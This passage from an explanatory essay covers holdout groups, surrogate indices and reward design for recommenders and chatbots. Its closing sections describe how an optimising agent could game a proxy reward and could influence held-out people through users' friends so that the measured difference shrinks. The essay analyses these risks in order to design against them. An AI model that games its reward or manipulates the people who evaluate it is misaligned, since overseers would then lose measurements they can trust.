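Random assignment still made the comparison fair, but the comparison was with an emergency feed, so the result may not apply to the feed people see in other years. The 24% is also uncertain because Bagchi and colleagues used a different definition of untrustworthy content, their period did not match the experiment exactly, and a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

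A short experiment can miss a large long-term effect on attitudes. If social media had raised political hostility by one standard deviation over 20 years, at a steady rate, three months would account for 0.0125 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take a holdout group of about 50,000 survey respondents. A short experiment also can't show that the long-term effect is large, so people who believe it is need other evidence.

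In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual posts. Users felt warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other after reading posts chosen by the ranking algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological timeline. The paper does not establish whether these immediate effects last.

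### What the control groups do in chatbot trials

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI and MIT in 2025, reports a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

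*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that by the end of the four-week trial, participants across the groups were less lonely, but they also socialised less with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising. Random assignment supports conclusions about the differences between voice and text, or between personal and impersonal conversation, but not about the effect of using a chatbot for four weeks.

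Other recent trials also compare one kind of conversation with another:

| Trial | What the comparison group did | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT, four weeks of use | Used another form of chatbot or had another kind of conversation | Effects of voice and of personal conversation |
| Cheng and colleagues, people's own conflicts | Discussed the conflict with a critical chatbot | Effect of flattery |
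| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy debates | Discussed the policy with a human persuader | Advantage of AI over people |

These comparisons help a developer decide how a chatbot should behave. But if both kinds of chatbot had made people less sociable by the same amount, the difference between them would be zero.

Comparing chatbot users with a group that has no chatbot would measure the total effect, but such a group is harder to arrange now that so many people use one. Researchers could recruit people who don't, give a random half of them access and ask the rest to wait, though people who have avoided chatbots until now may react differently from early adopters. Developers could more easily hold out a single feature. For example, they could withhold memory of past conversations from a random 1% of new accounts and test after a year whether the two groups want different things from the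 chatbot.

Those tests would have to take place outside the product if the holdout group had no access at all. Twitter could count the posts each group saw because both groups used Twitter, but people without access to a chatbot have no conversations with it to compare.

### Friends, rivals and people who leave

Comparing users with a randomised holdout group misses any effect that both groups share, and they can share effects because held-out people still talk to users. Suppose using the diet assistant lowers a person's concern about healthy food by 10 points, and living among other users lowers everybody's by a further 4. Users then end up 14 points below where they would be without the assistant, and the holdout group ends up 4 points below. The difference between the groups is 10 points, which leaves out the 4-point effect on everybody.

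Researchers can capture more of this by holding out whole schools or towns. But people in one town resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If every town contributes m people and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the required number of people rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 people per town and a correlation of only 0.02, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.98. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take about 6,200 people instead of 3,100. Some influence would still reach the holdout group through friendships between towns.

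People in the holdout group may use a rival assistant. Suppose 60% of them do, while 90% of those with access use the assistant being studied, and both assistants affect people in the same way. The share of people using an assistant then differs by only 30 percentage points between the groups, so an effect of 0.05 shrinks to a measured difference of 0.015, which takes about 35,000 people to detect. If the lottery affects people only through whether they use an assistant, researchers can divide the measured difference by 0.3 to estimate the effect on those whose use depended on the lottery.

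The smaller figure may be the relevant one for the company, because it measures the difference its own product makes. But if every company compared its users with people using a rival's assistant, each could truthfully report almost no influence, even if assistants together had changed everyone.

Attrition is a different problem because it can undo the randomisation. If an assistant upsets some users and they leave, a survey inside the product reaches only those who stayed. The holdout group loses nobody for that reason, so the two sets of respondents are no longer alike.

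Even when both groups lose the same share of people, the measured effect can be far off. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If 10% of each group doesn't answer, the true difference could in the worst case be about 10 points higher or lower than the measured one. Researchers usually reduce this uncertainty by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the missing people, which works only if people with similar recorded characteristics would have answered alike.

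In the Facebook study, 3.1% of users without ads who saw the invitation completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. At a response rate of 3.1%, getting 3,136 answers requires about 100,000 people to see the invitation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with and without weighting. They also checked whether ads had driven people away, and found that users with ads had on average been on Facebook slightly longer. This suggests ads hadn't, but it isn't conclusive because nobody surveyed the people who had left. A company that planned ahead could ask users for contact details that work outside the product, then survey everyone it had assigned, including former users.

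### How long, and compared with what world?

An effect can fade or build up over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test in which some people saw a page about new features when they first opened an updated application. The page affected page views at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant by the end of the third week, with about 300,000 people in each group. Google's users, by contrast, took weeks or months to change how they responded to ads. A one-week test would have exaggerated the importance of Microsoft's page and missed much of what Google found.

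The result also depends on whether people in the holdout group used the system earlier. Twitter kept new accounts in its holdout group off the ranked timeline from the day they joined. In the French study and the election experiments, researchers took something away from people who already had it. This measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. A person whose assistant persuaded them years ago that fast food is harmless may still believe it after giving up the assistant. The comparison would then show no difference between people who stopped and people who continued, because the assistant had already persuaded both groups. To avoid this, developers have to begin the holdout when they launch a product or when people first join.

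Even when a holdout starts early, its members still live in a society that the system can change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their result describes one person who stops seeing ads while everyone else continues. If ads disappeared for everybody, prices, products and Facebook's content would change too. Similarly, someone kept off a ranked feed can still read posts written to do well on one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may influence people by changing what others choose to post, which the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not capture.

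The same will apply to chatbots. A lottery among individuals measures only what personal access adds, since Alice's friends and doctor, for example, would have used assistants even if she had not. Comparing whole regions before and after a staggered launch gives a better estimate of the effect on a society, at least until every region has access.

### Withholding and exposing

Using a holdout group can harm people whether or not they get access to the system. If Nadia's therapy assistant works, the people without it lose months of help, but if it makes users dependent, it harms everyone with access. Nobody knows before launch which is true, and that uncertainty is what usually justifies a randomised trial in medicine. Releasing the assistant to everybody at once exposes more people to the same unknown risk and leaves nobody to compare them with.

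The justification for a holdout group weakens as evidence arrives. Researchers can set rules beforehand for ending the trial if one group does clearly worse, and can promise the holdout group access later. Both protect participants but shorten the comparison, so slow changes in what people want become harder to detect. It would also be hard to defend withholding a feature that people need for safety, such as a warning about suicide risk, just to keep a holdout group intact.

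Studies differ in how they handle consent. OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people. They also obtained participants' explicit consent and paid each of them $100. Guess and colleagues also used consenting volunteers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that no such board reviewed their study, although the people who took their survey agreed to its terms.

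Asking for consent changes what a study can measure. People who agree to give up a product for a year may be less attached to it than those who refuse, so the average effect among volunteers may not apply to other users. Volunteers also know which group they are in, which may affect their answers. Some will return to the product early. In the Facebook survey, 170 users accepted a real offer to leave for a month, and 113 of them completed the month. People should be free to change their minds, but as with rival systems, each person who returns makes the two groups more alike, so the study needs more people.

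## Can holdout groups supply reward as well as measurement?

A holdout group can show that an assistant has made its users easier to please, but by then the assistant may have been rewarded for doing so for months. Developers could try to use the group earlier, when they set the reward. They could ask people in the group to judge the assistant's work, or use differences between the group and the users to correct a quick measure such as thumbs-up ratings. They could also use records of people the system never affected to train a model of how preferences change on their own.

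### Held-out people as judges

Suppose a company keeps a random 1% of new customers off its meal-planning assistant for a year. Before the lottery, every customer states their goals, budget and health problems and writes a first request. The company could then score the assistant's plans for Alice like this:

1. Pick five held-out people whose answers before the lottery were close to Alice's.
2. Show them her first request, the facts she gave about herself and two plans from different versions of the assistant, in random order. Leave out the conversation and everything she wrote later, since the assistant may have influenced both.
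3. Ask which plan they would choose in her position, and fit a reward model to their answers.
4. Retire each judge after 20 comparisons, because reading the assistant's plans also exposes them to it.

Contractors who read the assistant's output every working day may come to share its tastes. Held-out judges would have seen very little of that output, and they come from the same population as the assistant's users.

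With a million customers, the holdout group has 10,000 members. If 3,000 agree to judge, they can give 60,000 verdicts (20 each), enough for 12,000 comparisons with five judges each. That is a small dataset compared with the million examples used to train Meta's heart model, and each new round of training would need new judges. The company would also have to keep some held-out people away from the plans altogether, or it would have nobody left to compare users with.

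Matching people is also difficult. Demographic details predict a person's opinions poorly, so the company should match people on their requests and goals. Even then, five people like Alice can only approximate her wishes, and a misleading plan could fool them as easily as it fools any other rater.

Neither Hohnhold and colleagues' account of Google's ad studies nor *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that uses held-out people's verdicts to reward a system. The closest design is Google's daily group, whose members saw a changed set of ads for one day after forming their habits on the usual ones. Their clicks were a kind of verdict from people the change had not yet affected.

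Google found that people who had seen poor ads for months became less willing to click, because they had learned to expect poor ads. Newcomers hadn't learned this, so a system rewarded for their clicks would overrate poor ads.

### Predicting a late result from early signs

A company can't wait a year to score every change, so it needs early measures that predict the later result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measures, called *surrogates*, using two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the surrogates but not the later outcome. The other is a set of historical records containing both. Researchers use the historical records to predict the later outcome from the surrogates, and this prediction is the *surrogate index*. They then compare the average index in the two groups of the experiment. If the relationship is linear,

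long-term effect = Σⱼ (effect on surrogate j) × (weight of surrogate j in the historical records)

Suppose the later outcome is the number of healthy meals people eat per week after a year. In past records, each extra meal cooked in the first week predicts 0.5 more healthy meals a year later, and each extra takeaway predicts 0.3 fewer. A new version of the assistant raises first-week cooking by 0.2 meals and takeaways by 0.5. The index predicts a change of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.05 healthy meals per week, even though people are cooking more.

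The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that once researchers know a person's surrogates and background, knowing whether that person received the change doesn't help them predict the later outcome. The method also assumes that the experiment assigned people fairly and that surrogates predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test the assumptions with these two datasets alone.

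Surrogacy is doubtful for the kind of influence that matters here, because an assistant that soothes Alice's worries might leave her first week of cooking unchanged but alter her diet months later. Hidden causes are also a problem. People with more free time may cook more both now and next year, which makes early cooking seem to affect later cooking more than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such errors can produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which early engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

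Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme. They built it from records from three other places and applied it to an experiment in Riverside, where training had raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years of follow-up.

| Data available after the programme began | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
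| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came close to the true figure, while simply extending the early effect would have given nearly twice that figure. With three months of data, the index was less accurate than extending the early effect. Even a good index may therefore need many months of data.

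An index has also served as an objective. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained rules for choosing which customers should receive an intervention. Rules trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice, but a rule trained on an index predicting 18-month revenue did better. This is evidence that a predicted outcome can guide a choice among customers, but not that it would stay reliable under repeated optimisation by an agent.

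### What Google began to optimise

Google took its weights from long experiments instead of historical correlations. Hohnhold and colleagues modelled how changes in ad quality would alter people's willingness to click over several months. Hohnhold and O'Brien measured quality by an ad's relevance and by the page it led to.

As a hypothetical example, if extra ads raised clicks by 5% at first but people gradually became 8% less willing to click, clicks would end up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of their original level, a loss of 3.4%. A team relying on a short test would see the initial gain and approve the extra ads.

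Google built the predicted change into the measure it used to judge short experiments. In 2011 it also changed the auction formula that determines which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. This and the later cut in mobile ads are good evidence that long comparisons can change what a large system optimises.

However, the new objective still counted clicks from people the ads had affected, so anything that made people click more was a gain, whether the ads had improved or people had become less careful. This kind of long-term measure would favour converting Bob.

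To protect users' standards, a developer has to subtract any change in those standards from their ratings. Suppose that after six months Alice and other users rate their meal plans 4 points higher than at the start. The company shows one set of plans to both users and held-out people, and the users rate it 3 points higher than the held-out people do. Only the remaining point may reflect better plans. An index could predict the equivalent shift for the next version from early signs. But subtracting the shift would also penalise an assistant that taught people to enjoy unfamiliar vegetables.

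### Which early measure to trust

Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their experiments typically last between three days and three months. The experts broadly agreed that an early measurement of the target itself is often hard to beat as a predictor, such as using visits in the first week to predict visits over six months. They distrusted complicated indices whose changes nobody could explain.

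*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) provides some evidence from Netflix. It compares launch decisions based on early predictions with decisions based on results after two months, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches that the early predictions would have led to, but the predictions correctly identified only 65% of the changes worth launching. These figures imply that about one test in ten deserved a launch. The 95% agreement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time.

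Other methods learn from a company's past tests. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) builds a weighted combination of early measures. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) covers cases where a company can observe the outcome it cares about, but the effect is too small to detect reliably. Its formula relies mostly on the early measure in small experiments and more on the true outcome as the number of people grows.

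The experts thought early and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, though Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The known exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, and removing the filters against clickbait and pages built to show ads had the largest effects. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, and most measures of their activity were higher, but after two years their activity was lower. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or sensational, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months.

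An agent rewarded on the first month's activity would have learned to remove Facebook's filters. Early measures therefore seem least reliable when a system can gain attention with material that people later dislike.

### Estimating natural preferences from logs

Records of past behaviour could also supply the standard for natural-change scoring. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* explains how to estimate users' *natural preferences* from such records. These are what users would have wanted under a recommender that picks items at random, which the paper treats as an approximation to having no recommender.

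Their model is a neural network that reads the lists a user has seen and the items they chose. It estimates the user's present preferences, then uses an assumed rule to turn these into a prediction of the next choice:

P(choose x) ∝ P(x in the list) × exp(β × match between x and the user's preferences)

The number β sets how consistently people choose what suits them. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. To estimate natural preferences, the researchers feed the network random lists, sample a choice from each prediction, add it to the history and repeat.

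They tested this on simulated users whose real preferences they knew, using 10,000 histories of ten choices each. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement. A penalised version gave equal weight to how well items suited users' current, initial and natural preferences. Both trained inside the learned model, as they would have to in practice.

| Score for the items users chose | Unpenalised: true / estimated | Penalised: true / estimated |
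|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 6.40 / 6.49 | 5.48 / 5.78 |
| By initial preferences | −1.24 / −0.80 | 5.61 / 4.94 |
| By natural preferences | −1.83 / 1.48 | 4.43 / 4.41 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about a seventh and greatly improved the other two scores. The learned model also ranked the recommenders correctly. But it estimated that the unpenalised recommender's choices would suit natural preferences (1.48), when they actually went against them (−1.83). A model that makes its largest error on the most manipulative system is useful for flagging problems but risky as a reward, because an agent could look for behaviour that the model scores too highly.

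The researchers also designed the simulation so that shifting people's preferences would be rewarded, and they gave the model the correct rule for how people choose. In a separate test, estimates remained fairly accurate when that rule was somewhat wrong. Real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change.

A real holdout group would provide a better check. If a platform gave some people random or unranked lists, developers could test whether the model predicted those people's later choices. They could also train the model on those choices, so it would have to extrapolate less. Neither step would reveal preferences directly, because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

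### A few results a year

Ordinary training can use a score for every answer, but a holdout comparison gives only one result for an entire version of a system, months later. If Alice's assistant has given a million answers and its users now care slightly less about healthy food, the result doesn't show which answers caused the change.

Hohnhold and colleagues describe working with "extremely small data" at Google, because each observation was a study of about three months. A company that could run ten such studies at once would get 40 results a year. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many organisations have too few. Google's quality measures also did not cover changes to page design, and the effects of those changes were much harder to model.

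Having few results is a bigger problem because each one contains random error. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that all have the same true effect and surveys 3,136 users of each. On average, the best-looking version will appear 0.033 standard deviations better than the typical one by chance. Many real effects on attitudes are about that size, so rewarding the best-looking version would often reward luck.

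Chance can also make an early measure look predictive when it isn't. If a lottery happens to put more keen cooks in one group, that group will cook more both in the first week and a year later, even if the assistant has no effect. Across many experiments, these chance differences create a correlation between early and late results. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves, then measure the early effect in one and the late effect in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are then independent, but each half gives a noisier estimate.

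The system may have changed by the time a result arrives. Many long holdouts test a product that developers keep updating, so the result describes a sequence of versions. A system that learns from both groups' data can change even if nobody updates it. Separating the groups' data avoids this, but the system in the experiment may then behave differently from the one the company launches.

### When the reward depends on the proxy

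An index learned from past experiments is based on data from when nobody was trying to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company finding that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The company could then send a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without giving people a lasting reason to return. A product team might try a few such tricks, but reinforcement learning would search for them systematically.

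Adding more measures makes this harder. Athey and colleagues point out that clicks may predict purchases for informative ads but not for clickbait, and that adding time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error. But an agent can learn to raise both without increasing purchases. Developers could correct the index by running new long-term experiments, but these would take months, and the agent might find another weakness within days of training on the corrected version.

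Using held-out people in the reward can also give an agent a reason to influence them. If their verdicts are the reward, the agent could gain through their friends:

```
action → user → held-out friend's wants or beliefs → friend's judgment → reward
```

If the reward instead penalises any difference between users and the holdout group, the agent can increase its reward by changing the holdout group too. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' views by 10 points. If it also encourages users to pass on its advice, and their friends in the holdout group shift by 6 points, the measured difference falls to 4 even though the assistant has influenced more people.

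No experiment described here measures the strength of this possible incentive. It would probably be weak in training that scores one answer at a time, since a single answer has almost no effect on the group's average. It could be stronger if developers repeatedly kept whichever version showed the smallest difference. Hiding the list of held-out people would not remove the incentive, because an assistant that encourages everyone to share its advice would reach them anyway.

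Developers could keep a second holdout group in randomly chosen towns where the company has not launched the assistant, and never use that group's answers in the reward. If the two groups' answers began to differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant would probably have influenced the first group through its users.
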